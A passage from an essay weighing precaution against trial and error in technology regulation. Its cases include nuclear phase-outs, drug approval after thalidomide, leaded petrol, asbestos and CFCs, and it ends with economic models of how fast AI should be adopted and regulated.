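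A second study also found more deaths, but in summer. The Japanese government had responded to the shortage with a campaign to save electricity. It set targets for cutting use by up to 15% in some regions and urged people to use fans or set their air conditioners no lower than 28°C. In *Energy Saving May Kill*, He and Tanaka (2023) found that hot days became deadlier in regions with higher targets. They estimate that the campaign led to nearly 7,710 premature deaths a year. They also calculate that higher prices explain only 10 to 30% of the fall in electricity use, which may be why a study of prices alone found no extra deaths from heat.

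The two studies may have measured separate effects, in which case the true toll is higher than either figure. But the gap between them shows how much the estimate depends on what researchers choose to measure. Some of these deaths could also have been avoided even with the reactors closed, because a government facing the same shortage could have told elderly people to keep their air conditioners on.

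Germany responded to Fukushima by closing eight reactors immediately and the rest in stages by 2023. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) trained a machine-learning model on each power plant's hourly output under different conditions, then used it to predict what the plants would have produced if the reactors had stayed open. They estimate that the phase-out removed 53 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity in an average year, that hard coal replaced more than half of it, and that the extra air pollution caused more than 1,100 deaths a year. They put the total cost at $12 billion a year, mostly from those deaths.

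The researchers calculated the deaths by multiplying the extra pollution by estimates of how deadly pollution is, so the result depends on those estimates. The Japanese studies instead found the deaths in mortality records. When the researchers used readings from air monitors instead of reported emissions, the estimated damage from deaths fell from $8.7 billion to $4.3 billion a year, partly because this method counted only people living within 20 kilometres of a plant. The phase-out may have encouraged Germany to build wind and solar power faster, since the government raised its target for renewable electricity after the decision. The journal version (2022) gives a lower and wider range for the total cost, €3 billion to €8 billion a year.

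Whether the phase-out was worth its cost depends on the accidents it prevented. In *Out of phase*, a summary of the research, Deschenes (2022) concedes that this benefit is hard to measure. A rough calculation can assume that a major accident would cost €200 billion, a round number in the range of official estimates for Fukushima. At €3 billion a year, the phase-out would then pay for itself only if it prevented one such accident every 67 years, and at €8 billion only if it prevented one every 25 years. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for a combined 14,500 years or so and had produced two accidents of the highest severity, at Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, the ten reactors that Germany closed by 2017 would have one about every 700 years. Even if an accident cost €1 trillion, the phase-out would still appear to cost more than the accidents it prevented.

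That conclusion is fairly solid for Germany, because thousands of reactor-years give some idea of the odds of an accident, and because a nuclear accident, however terrible, can do only limited harm. It also depends on coal, since a country that closed its coal plants before its reactors would have avoided most of the deaths.

### The price of a reactor

Critics of nuclear regulation make the larger claim that safety rules made American reactors so expensive that utilities stopped ordering them. Construction costs began rising before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. They increased by 190% among 48 reactors that companies began between 1967 and 1978 and finished before the accident, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

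In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) investigated why nuclear plants became more expensive to build. Between 1976 and 1987, 72% of the increase came from indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. A government database from the time listed several causes, including a growing number of safety rules, designs that kept changing in response to them, rework and low morale. Skilled workers at the building sites were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, often because they were waiting for tools, materials or another crew.

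To separate these causes, Eash-Gates and colleagues modelled one part of the plant in detail, the airtight containment building around the reactor. They attributed about 30% of the rise in its cost from 1976 to 2017 to safety staff and procedures that interfered directly with construction. This figure doesn't measure the effect of regulation on the cost of nuclear power, though people sometimes quote it that way, because the direct cost of the containment building was only 3 to 4% of the cost of the plant. But the 30% also leaves out less direct effects of regulation. For example, the largest single source of the later increase was a thicker steel shell, which the manufacturer adopted as part of a new design meant to be simpler and safer.

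*Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) compared two cost models of the same kind of reactor entering service in 1987, one with typical American construction experience and one with better experience. The typical plant cost $2.5 billion and took 98 months, while the better one cost $1.5 billion and took 72. In the model, the regulator caused 22.2% of the extra cost and 13% of the extra time, and designers and managers caused more of both. These shares depend on the model's assumptions. If the builders were somewhat less competent than the model assumes, their share of the extra cost would rise from 26% to 38%. Both plants were built under the rules of their day, so the comparison leaves out whatever those rules added to the cost of every plant.

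International comparisons suggest that rising costs are not inherent in nuclear power. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, collected costs for 349 reactors in several countries. In South Korea, according to AEI, an American think tank that favours free markets, the cost per kilowatt fell by about half between a reactor begun in 1972 and two that followed in the 1990s. Roger Pielke, a political scientist at AEI, thinks the largest cause of the increase in American costs was that regulations changed during construction (ExchangeMonitor, *Growing cost of U.S. nuclear construction is triggered by policy decisions*, 2026).

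Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, accuse Lovering and colleagues of choosing their data selectively. They also object that the study used "overnight" costs, which leave out interest by treating a reactor as if it were built in one night. This objection can help either side. Much of the cost of a delay, including one caused by a regulator, is interest, so overnight costs can understate both the cost of nuclear power and the cost of caution.

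Regulation, then, probably explains a substantial part of the American increase, but nobody has measured its share well. Even a good measurement would not settle whether the rules were too strict, because none of these studies estimates how many accidents the rules prevented.

### Two ways to be wrong about a drug

Drug regulators can err by approving a harmful or useless drug or by keeping a good one from patients. The drug thalidomide gave them an unusually clear comparison between two countries.

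The West German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in October 1957, without a prescription. It seemed very safe because even large overdoses did not kill. In September 1960 an American company applied to sell it in the United States, where an application took effect after sixty days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the evidence of safety was poor and kept sending the application back. Early in 1961 she read a report in a British medical journal that the drug could damage nerves, and she asked the company to show that it would not harm a fetus.

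In November 1961 the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz told Grünenthal that he suspected thalidomide of causing severe birth defects. The company withdrew it within two weeks. By then the drug had harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide, according to *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025), including several thousand in West Germany. The FDA counted 17 in the United States, most of them children of women who had received samples handed out to doctors.

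Kelsey had not predicted the birth defects. She stopped the drug because the company had not supplied the evidence it was required to provide. This is a problem for Wildavsky's view that officials must know what they are preventing. Putting the burden of proof on the company can protect people from a danger nobody has identified, but it does so by delaying every drug that lacks good evidence, including those that would have saved lives.

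The scandal led Congress to pass the Kefauver-Harris amendments in 1962. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and they had to wait for the FDA's approval. The economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known assessment of the law in 1973. Companies had introduced about 40 new drugs a year before the law and introduced about 16 a year after it. Using a model that predicted the number of new drugs from the size of the market, fitted to data from before the law, Peltzman projected that the number would have stayed near its old level without the law.

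Peltzman then asked whether the lost drugs had been worth having. He reasoned that if doctors had been prescribing useless drugs before 1962, sales of new drugs should have dropped as doctors found out, and the law should have made the drop smaller. He saw little sign of this, and concluded that the law had prevented little waste while depriving patients of valuable drugs. He estimated the net loss to consumers as equivalent to a 5 to 10% tax on their drug purchases. He also pointed out that Kelsey had kept thalidomide off the market under the old law.

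His reasoning assumes that doctors can tell from experience whether a drug works, but strong evidence shows that they often couldn't. After 1962 the FDA had to review the effectiveness of drugs it had approved since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. By 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, and doctors had been prescribing these for years. Many were combinations or variants, so the proportion does not apply directly to the new drugs that Peltzman counted. Many illnesses get better by themselves, and a doctor who sees a few dozen patients cannot easily tell whether the drug made them recover. Drug companies run controlled trials because trial and error teaches little when nobody can recognise the errors.

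Other critics questioned how much of the fall the law had caused. Introductions of new drugs had already dropped sharply from their peak in the late 1950s, and they also declined in countries that had not passed such a law. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain. Between the early and the late 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If the American figure would have fallen threefold anyway, American regulation roughly doubled the cost of developing a drug, which is a large effect but smaller than the one Peltzman found.

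Practolol, a heart drug, shows how hard it is to count the people harmed by delays in approving drugs. William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist who criticised the slowness of American approvals, estimated in the 1970s that practolol could save 10,000 American lives a year. Doctors in Britain, who were already using it, then discovered that it damaged some patients' eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and the manufacturer withdrew it from general use in 1975. Wardell was still right about this type of drug, because others like it proved safe and saved many lives.

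Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat asked a more precise question in a study that first appeared in 2015, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* By convention, a trial counts as a success only if a drug with no effect would have had at most a 2.5% chance of passing. A looser threshold lets through more useless drugs but rejects fewer good ones. In simplified form, the expected harm is

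The expected harm from mistakes in drug approval is the sum of two parts. The first is the share of drugs that are useless, multiplied by the chance of approving a useless drug and the harm from doing so. The second is the share of drugs that are good, multiplied by the chance of rejecting a good drug and the harm from doing so.

Suppose companies test 100 drugs, of which 50 work. If the regulator accepts a 2.5% chance of approving any given useless drug, trials of a typical size lead it to approve about 1 useless drug and reject 10 good ones. If it accepts a 20% chance, the same trials lead it to approve 10 useless drugs and reject about 1 good one. When the disease is deadly and has no other treatment, rejecting a good drug may be ten times as bad as approving a useless one, and the looser threshold reduces the total harm by more than three-quarters. When the disease is mild and the side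 effects are serious, approving a useless drug may be ten times as bad as rejecting a good one, and the stricter threshold reduces the harm by the same proportion.

Isakov and colleagues replaced these invented weights with American data on the burden of 25 of the deadliest diseases, and also chose the best size for each trial. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, the best threshold was between 23.9% and 27.8%, about ten times the conventional threshold. For prostate cancer, which many patients survive for years, it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, so the conventional threshold was too loose. A single threshold for all diseases is bound to be too strict for some patients and too loose for others.

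The calculation is weakest on what would happen after a regulator changed the threshold. If one useless drug in four could pass, companies might bring forward more useless drugs, and the share of proposed drugs that work would fall. Patients might also leave a treatment that helps for one that doesn't. Still, the calculation shows how to argue about caution without a general principle when people know roughly how bad each mistake would be, as drug regulators do from thousands of earlier drugs.

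### Warnings that went unheeded

Nielsen lists asbestos, leaded petrol and CFCs (gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans) among inventions whose early critics "got little traction".

| Hazard | Early warning | First major restriction | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | 1898, a British factory inspector | 1931, British rules on factory dust | 1999, Britain and the European Union |
| Leaded petrol | 1922, a chemist at the US Public Health Service | 1973, American limits on lead content | 1996, United States; 2021, Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars |
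| CFCs | 1974, a paper by two chemists | 1978, American ban on most spray cans | 1996, end of nearly all production in rich countries |

Lead was a known poison when General Motors found in 1921 that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. William Mansfield Clark of the Public Health Service warned about the exhaust in October 1922, a few months before the first sale. In 1924 several workers who made the additive went mad and died. At a government conference in 1925, the physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that lead would build up so slowly that everyone would be using the fuel before the public noticed the danger. A committee then examined a few hundred drivers and garage workers and found no good grounds for a ban, but it asked the government to keep studying the question as use of the fuel grew.

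That was a reasonable plan for trial and error, but the government did not carry it out. For about forty years, a laboratory funded by the lead and car industries did most of the research. Independent scientists challenged its findings in the 1960s, and the United States began to reduce the lead in petrol in the 1970s. Lead levels in Americans' blood fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980. Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated in 2022 that childhood exposure had lowered the IQ of Americans then alive by a total of 824 million points, or about 2.6 points each. Nobody could have seen such a loss in any one child, so it took an organised search to find the harm.

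The harm from asbestos was slow to emerge because the cancers it causes typically appear twenty to forty years after a person breathes in the dust. The factory inspector Lucy Deane described the injuries to workers' lungs in 1898, and a British study in 1930 found scarring in a large share of workers with long exposure. The rules that followed covered only some factories. Richard Doll established the link with lung cancer in 1955, and researchers in South Africa linked asbestos to another cancer, mesothelioma, in 1960. A Dutch analysis estimated that a ban in 1965, instead of 1993, would have spared the Netherlands about 34,000 victims. Asbestos was used to protect people from fire, and the analysis covered the people it saved in less detail.

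People acted comparatively fast on CFCs. Refrigerators around 1930 contained gases that could poison a family or catch fire, and CFCs did neither. For over forty years nobody warned of the danger, because nobody knew the relevant chemistry. A regulator that demanded proof of safety in 1930 would probably have approved them. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that the gases would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. Four years later, when the damage was still a prediction, the United States banned most spray cans that used CFCs. British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to cut production, in 1987.

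Precaution at the start might have stopped leaded petrol and could have limited asbestos, but it would have done nothing about CFCs. Correction worked well for CFCs once independent scientists had looked at the problem, but badly for leaded petrol and asbestos, where the companies that profited also controlled much of the evidence. Defenders of trial and error can fairly say that lead and asbestos show what happens when people fail to correct their mistakes, but it is a serious practical flaw in the method that people neglected this step for fifty years when money was at stake.

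### Counting false alarms

The EU's European Environment Agency collected such cases in two reports called *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*. The first, in 2001, covered fourteen hazards, including asbestos, CFCs, overfishing and mad cow disease. The second, in 2013, added leaded petrol and many others. Both reports argue that governments ignored credible warnings for too long and that earlier action would have saved lives and money.

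The editors chose most of the cases because the warnings had turned out to be right. Suppose scientists issue 1,000 early warnings. A report could accurately tell the stories of fourteen correct ones in full, and it would read the same whether 50 or 950 of the 1,000 were correct. Someone deciding whether to act on a new warning needs to know how often such warnings are right, and they can't learn that from a collection of confirmed disasters.

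For the agency's 2013 report, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined this objection by looking for false alarms, meaning cases in which a government restricted something that later proved harmless. They found 88 examples that other writers had put forward, often as evidence that regulators overreact, but judged only four to be real false alarms: the 1976 American vaccination campaign against swine flu, restrictions on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on irradiated food, and a response to southern leaf blight, a maize disease. In many of the other cases, the risk had turned out to be real or scientists had not yet settled the question. In some, the government had never acted on the alarm.

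The swine flu campaign illustrates the harm a false alarm can do. After the virus killed one soldier at an army base in New Jersey, the government vaccinated more than 40 million people within a few months. The epidemic never came, but several hundred of those vaccinated developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, and the government stopped the campaign.

Only four of the 88 examples held up, which damages the case they were compiled to support. It does not follow that only one precaution in twenty is mistaken, because the 88 cases are a sample of accusations, and nobody has a list of all the precautions that governments have taken. Some mistaken restrictions could never be recognized as mistakes, because a government that keeps a product off the market also prevents the experience that might have shown it to be harmless.

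Hansen and Tickner's definition also leaves out the most common complaint about precaution, that the remedy does more harm than the danger. Nuclear accidents are a real hazard, so Germany's phase-out would not count as a false alarm under their definition, even if it killed 1,100 people a year. Thalidomide counts as a justified alarm, but that does not show that every delay under the 1962 law did more good than harm. Assessing those decisions requires estimating both the harm a precaution prevents and the harm it causes, as Isakov and colleagues did for drugs.

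### Organisations that rarely fail

Some organisations seem to avoid both accidents and inactivity. In the 1980s the political scientist Todd La Porte and colleagues at Berkeley, including Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, studied American air traffic control, a California power company with a nuclear plant, and the Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers. All three did dangerous work constantly and almost never had a major failure. On a carrier, crews with an average age of about twenty launched and landed jets a minute or less apart, on a moving deck covered with fuel and weapons.

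The Berkeley group called them high-reliability organisations. It watched them at work for long periods and found that they shared several habits. Different people checked the same thing independently. In quiet times the organisations followed ranks and written procedures, but when the pace increased, authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem, and even a junior sailor could stop a landing. Managers rewarded people who reported their own mistakes. In a 1991 article with Paula Consolini, La Porte wrote that these organisations learned by trial and error in small matters but could not rely on it for the worst failures, because the next error might leave them no chance to try again.

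Naval aviation, civil aviation and the nuclear industry all learned from serious accidents, so their safety records do not clearly refute Wildavsky, who had mocked the idea of "trial without error". American naval aviation lost 776 aircraft in 1954 alone. In 1967 a fire on the carrier *Forrestal* killed 134 men, and the Navy changed how it trained every crew to fight fires. Sailors told the Berkeley group that their procedures were written in blood. Congress created the Federal Aviation Administration in 1958, two years after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon and killed 128 people, and the nuclear industry set up its own inspection body after Three Mile Island. Eguiluz and colleagues credit regulation with the improvement in air safety, from one fatal crash in 25,000 departures in North America in 1959 to odds of one in 29 million in recent years in the United States or the EU.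 Regulation did bring about much of that improvement, but investigators wrote many of the rules after studying crashes.

Organisations therefore seem to reach high reliability after many survivable accidents with a technology they have come to understand. Reaching it is still an achievement, and it shows that deaths don't have to continue at the same rate as organisations learn. The Berkeley group chose organisations already known for their safety, so its work can't show how often others with the same habits failed.

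Nuclear weapons are a better test, because their operators could not risk even one accidental war in order to learn from it. When the political scientist Scott Sagan searched the American records for *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he expected to find support for the Berkeley group's optimism, but he found a series of dangerous incidents. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear. This set off alarms at other bases, and at one in Wisconsin a wiring fault sounded the signal to launch interceptors armed with nuclear weapons. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them. Sagan also found that the military had often kept such incidents quiet or explained them away, so it learned less from them than it could have. It avoided disaster every time, but it's hard to say how much of that was due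 to skill.

### Losses that leave no trace

Americans could see from West Germany what thalidomide would have done in their own country. Such comparisons are rare. When everyone takes the same precaution, nobody sees what would have happened without it, and people may decide that the danger was exaggerated. Scientists can sometimes use a model to estimate the harm avoided. A NASA group led by Paul Newman calculated in 2009 that, if CFC production had kept growing, two-thirds of the world's ozone would have been gone by 2065. They could do this because they understood the chemistry. Nobody has a model nearly as good for nuclear safety rules or a cautious approach to a new technology.

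Forgone benefits are just as hard to see. Peltzman could estimate the number of missing drugs only by assuming that the 1950s trend would have continued, and he could not know which diseases those drugs would have treated. A few large discoveries account for much of the value of medical research, so losing one drug like penicillin could harm a country for decades, far more than losing ten minor ones would.

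The most important gap in this record is extinction, since every case had survivors. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in 2010 that observers will tend to underestimate the frequency of disasters large enough to prevent observers from existing, an effect they called the "anthropic shadow". The philosopher Teruji Thomas disagrees, arguing that survival is still ordinary evidence that the risk was low. Even if Thomas is right, surviving a risk for only a few decades is weak evidence that it is low.

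Near misses are the closest substitute, because people survive to study them. Nielsen counts at least two occasions when one man prevented a full nuclear exchange. Vasili Arkhipov opposed firing a nuclear torpedo from a Soviet submarine in 1962, and Stanislav Petrov judged in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was false. Historians still argue about how close either incident came to starting a war, since other people might have stopped it later.

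CFCs may also have been a near miss. Nobody in 1930 chose chlorine to protect the ozone layer. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, pointed out in his Nobel lecture that manufacturers could have based similar products on bromine, which destroys ozone far more effectively. He thought this would have caused an ozone hole everywhere and in every season by the 1970s, before scientists knew enough to explain it.

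## When it pays to wait for more information

A delay is useful if it brings information, and that information needs a source. The American delay over thalidomide was useful because West Germans were already taking the drug. A regulator who held back CFCs for a few years in 1930 would have learned nothing about the ozone layer. Economists have worked on this problem since the 1970s, and since 2023 several have applied that work to AI.

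### The value of keeping a choice open

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a wilderness when nobody knows how much it is worth. People can still develop it later if they leave it alone now, but they can't restore it once it is built on. The chance of learning more therefore gives preservation extra value, which a planner misses by comparing only today's expected benefits. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result for a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He found that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk.

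Economists use the term "option value", or more strictly "quasi-option value", for the gain from postponing an irreversible choice until more is known. According to an OECD chapter on the subject, this gain exists only when there is uncertainty, the choice is irreversible and there is an opportunity to learn.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a technology has a 90% chance of being worth +10 and a 10% chance of being worth −50, and that nobody can give it up after adopting it. Waiting one period multiplies all later values by 0.9, because people go without the benefits in the meantime.

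| Choice | Assumption | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full use now | None needed | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 | 4 |
| Wait one period | Time alone reveals the truth | 0.9 × (0.9 × 10) | 8.1 |
| Wait one period | Time reveals nothing | 0.9 × 4 | 3.6 |
| One-tenth scale now, then decide | The trial reveals the truth, and harm grows with scale | 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 9) | 7.69 |
| One-tenth scale now, then decide | The trial reveals the truth, but any use brings the full harm | 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 9) | 3.19 |

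If time alone reveals the truth, waiting is worth about twice as much as going ahead, because people avoid the bad outcome altogether. A planner who worked with averages would treat the technology as if it were certain to be worth 4, and would go ahead because a delay cuts this to 3.6. Waiting is better than full use as long as the period has more than about a 9% chance of revealing the truth. If the truth is certain to emerge eventually, waiting is worthwhile for up to seven periods.

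If using the technology is the only way to learn whether it is harmful, waiting wastes time, and the small trial is by far the best choice provided that its harm is also small. Anyone who puts the chance of harm between about 2% and 64% should prefer this trial both to full use and to giving up the technology. This is a strong argument for Wildavsky's method, and it doesn't depend on people agreeing about how dangerous the technology is.

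A trial is less attractive when any use can cause the full harm. It then postpones nine-tenths of the benefits without reducing the initial danger, so the choice is close to all or nothing. If the possible loss is 50, full use is best. If it is 100, full use would be worth −1 and the trial −1.81, so people should never use the technology. Yudkowsky's argument about superintelligence can be put in these terms, since he thinks that no trial small enough to be safe would reveal the truth about the danger.

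### Forty years to adopt a technology

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) presents a model in which waiting gradually reveals whether a new technology is dangerous. The economy has many sectors, and each can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have disastrous uses that come to light at a random date. Such a disaster would damage every sector using the technology, in proportion to how capable the technology had become by then, and some of those sectors would be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. A sector should switch once the extra output is worth more than the expected loss from being unable to switch back.

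In their numerical example, the new technology starts with a 20% chance of eventually causing a disaster, which would take 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the sectors using the technology would then be unable to give it up, and the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. By Bayes' rule, 20 years without a disaster lower the probability from 20% to about 8%, and 40 years lower it to about 3%. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, the best policy takes about 40 years to reach full adoption. The least dangerous sectors switch first, and most of the switching happens in the second half of the period.

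If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year instead, full adoption should take almost 60 years. In the model, faster improvement justifies slower adoption for two reasons. The damage the technology could do also grows faster. And when its benefits grow nearly as fast as people discount the future, most of their value lies far ahead, so a few years' delay makes little difference to the total. But in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it sooner.

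The long wait depends partly on Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that the new technology is at first no better than the old one, so the earliest adopters would gain nothing from it. Under their rule for switching, with their lower growth figure, no sector should switch for about 18 years. If the new technology were 20% better from the start, the first sectors should switch after about three years, although full adoption would still take about 35 years. The model is therefore better evidence for adopting a technology gradually than for keeping it entirely out of use at first.

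Firms in this model adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. A tax on each sector equal to the expected harm that its firms ignore would correct this, but the government would have to know that harm for every sector. A simpler rule keeps the technology out of the most dangerous sectors for a time and lets firms in the other sectors choose freely. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that whenever firms ignore part of the harm, some rule of this kind improves on leaving them alone.

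They also assume that people learn about the danger at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. They do this for simplicity, and argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. In the worked example, this assumption accounts for the difference between 8.1 and 3.6.

### Learning through use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption. In his model, people can discover any harm only by using the technology, and the more they use it, the more likely they are to discover the harm. He calls this learning by doing, in contrast to "lab learning", which goes on regardless of use.

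Suppose the figures in the worked example are gains and losses per period, and people can abandon the technology after the first of two periods. If they could learn nothing, they should adopt it only if the chance of harm were below 17%. If one period of full use is certain to reveal any harm, they should accept a chance of nearly 28%, because they could stop after that period if the technology proved harmful. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of the research, describes this as turning the precautionary argument on its head.

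When adoption is irreversible, the best choice depends on what the planner believed beforehand. An optimist, who would otherwise have adopted the technology everywhere, should hold off on some uses in case bad news arrives. A pessimist may have a reason to adopt it in some uses to learn about the rest. At an 18% chance of harm, a planner who would otherwise refuse the technology should adopt it in about 45% of its possible uses, even though those adoptions can't be undone.

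Gans agrees that laboratories work well for drugs and building materials, but thinks they work less well when the harm depends on how people respond. Generative AI, for example, may at first discourage pupils and make them harder for schools to assess, but later give them personal tuition. No laboratory test would show how teachers and pupils eventually adapt. This argument is persuasive for harms like misinformation or lost jobs. Gans says that most of the recent concern is about such harms, which resemble those people feared from the internet, and his case for speed is mostly about them. That case doesn't extend to a harm that could become permanent for everyone during a first period of use.

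He was responding to an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies. VoxEU's *How quickly should we adopt AI?* reports that many experts supported the letter in March 2023. The letter called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. During the pause, developers and independent experts were to agree on safety protocols that would make advanced systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

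Gans describes this as a pause on adoption, but the letter called only for a pause in training stronger systems. GPT-4 would have stayed in use, so its users could have kept finding its faults, but they would have had to wait longer to gain experience with its successors. The letter also included a plan for producing information during the pause, though it is hard to know how much experts could have learned in six months about systems nobody had built.

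In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Project Syndicate, 2024), Gans proposes more small experiments instead of a pause, so that people can find harms while the damage can still be limited. This corresponds to the trial worth 7.69 in the worked example, and both depend on a small experiment being able to do only a small amount of harm.

### When developers and regulators disagree

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, asked how a government could get a developer to run the right trial. In their model, a developer can release an AI system to everybody or first test it on a limited number of users. A small test can be surprisingly informative because the first few users contribute the most. Under one plausible setting of the model, a test with 1% of the users needed for certainty has a 10% chance of producing the information.

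Economists usually recommend making a company pay for the damage it does. Guerreiro and colleagues show why this may fail when developers are more optimistic than everyone else. Suppose a product would bring its developer 10 if it is safe and cost 50 in damages if it is not. If the chance of harm is 20%, releasing it is worth −2 on average. But a developer who believes the chance is 2% expects to gain 8.8 after paying any damages, and so releases it. The government could instead charge developers in advance for the expected harm, but to set the charge correctly it must know what the developer believes, and developers would pay less if they pretended to be pessimists.

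Guerreiro and colleagues find that a two-stage rule avoids both problems. The regulator first decides whether the system can be released to everyone immediately or needs a limited test, and then uses the test results to approve or withdraw it. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes, because the rule limits the number of users directly. They cite Project Glasswing as a real example of a limited release, in which Anthropic gave only selected users access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026.

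In an earlier version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) concluded instead that approval or mandatory testing was not enough, but that combining testing with liability came close to the best outcome if testing was cheap. This change is a reason to be cautious about basing policy directly on such a model.

Their main result also requires that the developer can withdraw the system. They treat irreversible release as a special case in which the future has no weight, so a test cannot inform any later decision. The regulator then allows systems whose expected benefits exceed their expected harm and forbids the rest. This understates the value of testing if, as in the worked example, people cannot undo the tenth they have already adopted but can still refuse the other nine-tenths.

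### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

Each of these models either lets people learn in only one of the two ways or compares the two separately. Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) puts both into one model. Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), covered only learning by doing.

In the new model, one firm chooses how far to scale up a technology in each period, and it can never scale back down. The technology is either good, so that society gains more as the scale grows, or bad, so that society loses more. Both the firm and the regulator learn about the technology as the scale grows and as time passes, and the two kinds of learning can interact. For example, some side effects may appear only when enough people have used a technology for long enough. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator and may know much more. It is also more willing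 than society to take risks, because it ignores some of the harm to others or collects an outsized share of the gains.

The regulator can choose taxes, subsidies and limits of almost any form, and can base them on everything the firm has done so far. But the regulator does not know what the firm has learned, and may not know exactly how willing it is to take risks. Koh and Sanguanmoo therefore look for the policy that gives society the best result in the worst case.

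They propose an adaptive speed limit. In each period, the regulator works out how far it would scale up the technology if it were in charge, given what it knows at that point. The firm may not exceed that level, and below it the firm pays no tax and gets no subsidy.

The first theorem is that no policy offers a better guarantee than the speed limit, whatever the firm may have learned and however keen on risk it is. No policy can guarantee more than society would get if the regulator made every choice itself, because the firm might know nothing that the regulator doesn't. The harder part of the proof is showing that the speed limit never does worse than this.

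A firm that goes up to the ceiling does what the regulator would have done. If it stops short, it is giving up gains that it values more than society does, so it must have seen bad news or have reason to expect news worth waiting for. Society would want to slow down for the same reason. The ceiling therefore keeps the firm from going too far but still lets it stop earlier when its private knowledge gives it reason for caution. A tax on scale could backfire by making a firm stop early even when it has learned that the technology is good.

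In the worked example, if people can learn whether the technology is dangerous just by waiting, the ceiling on its use is zero in the first period and rises to full use after good news. If they can learn only by using it, and harm grows with scale, the ceiling starts at one-tenth. It rises to full use if the trial goes well and stays at one-tenth if it goes badly. A fixed ceiling of one-tenth would prevent wider use even after a good trial, while having no ceiling would leave the whole of society unable to escape the harm if the news was bad.

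The second theorem is about whether the regulator would keep its word. A policy that looks best at the start can become unattractive later, and a firm that foresees this may exploit the change. For technologies with a finite number of possible scales, Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, among the policies with the best guarantee, only the adaptive speed limit would never give the regulator reason to switch to a plainly better policy. For example, if the regulator had promised the firm a reward for moving towards the ceiling, the regulator would later do better to cancel the reward, so that a firm with bad news would be freer to stop.

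The result still holds if waiting also gives people time to make the technology safer, for example by developing vaccines or new laws. In that version, a bad technology can become a good one over time, but this is less likely if people have already scaled it up a long way. The regulator accounts for this when setting the ceiling.

### Who sets the limit, and for how many firms

The theorems assume a regulator that wants what society wants. A real regulator may worry more about being blamed for accidents than about the benefits people lose through delay, and it would then set the ceiling too low. In the model, the ceiling restrains an overeager firm, but nothing corrects an overcautious or captured regulator. The same is true of the two-stage rule, which Guerreiro and colleagues judge by the regulator's own beliefs. The firm in *Technology Speed Limits* is also never more cautious than society.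 If fear of lawsuits or scandal made the firm more cautious, a ceiling would not speed it up.

The model also treats the speed limit as absolute. A firm that exceeded it would face an infinite penalty, so no firm ever does. Real regulators would have to decide how to measure the scale of an AI system and then detect when someone had exceeded the limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them, and how to monitor and enforce them.

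The benefit of a small trial depends on having a single developer. If ten companies each run the trial at one-tenth scale at the same time, the technology is already in full use, and its expected value is 4 rather than 7.69. A ceiling for each company therefore does not cap total use, and somebody would have to divide the total allowance among rivals, some of them in other countries.

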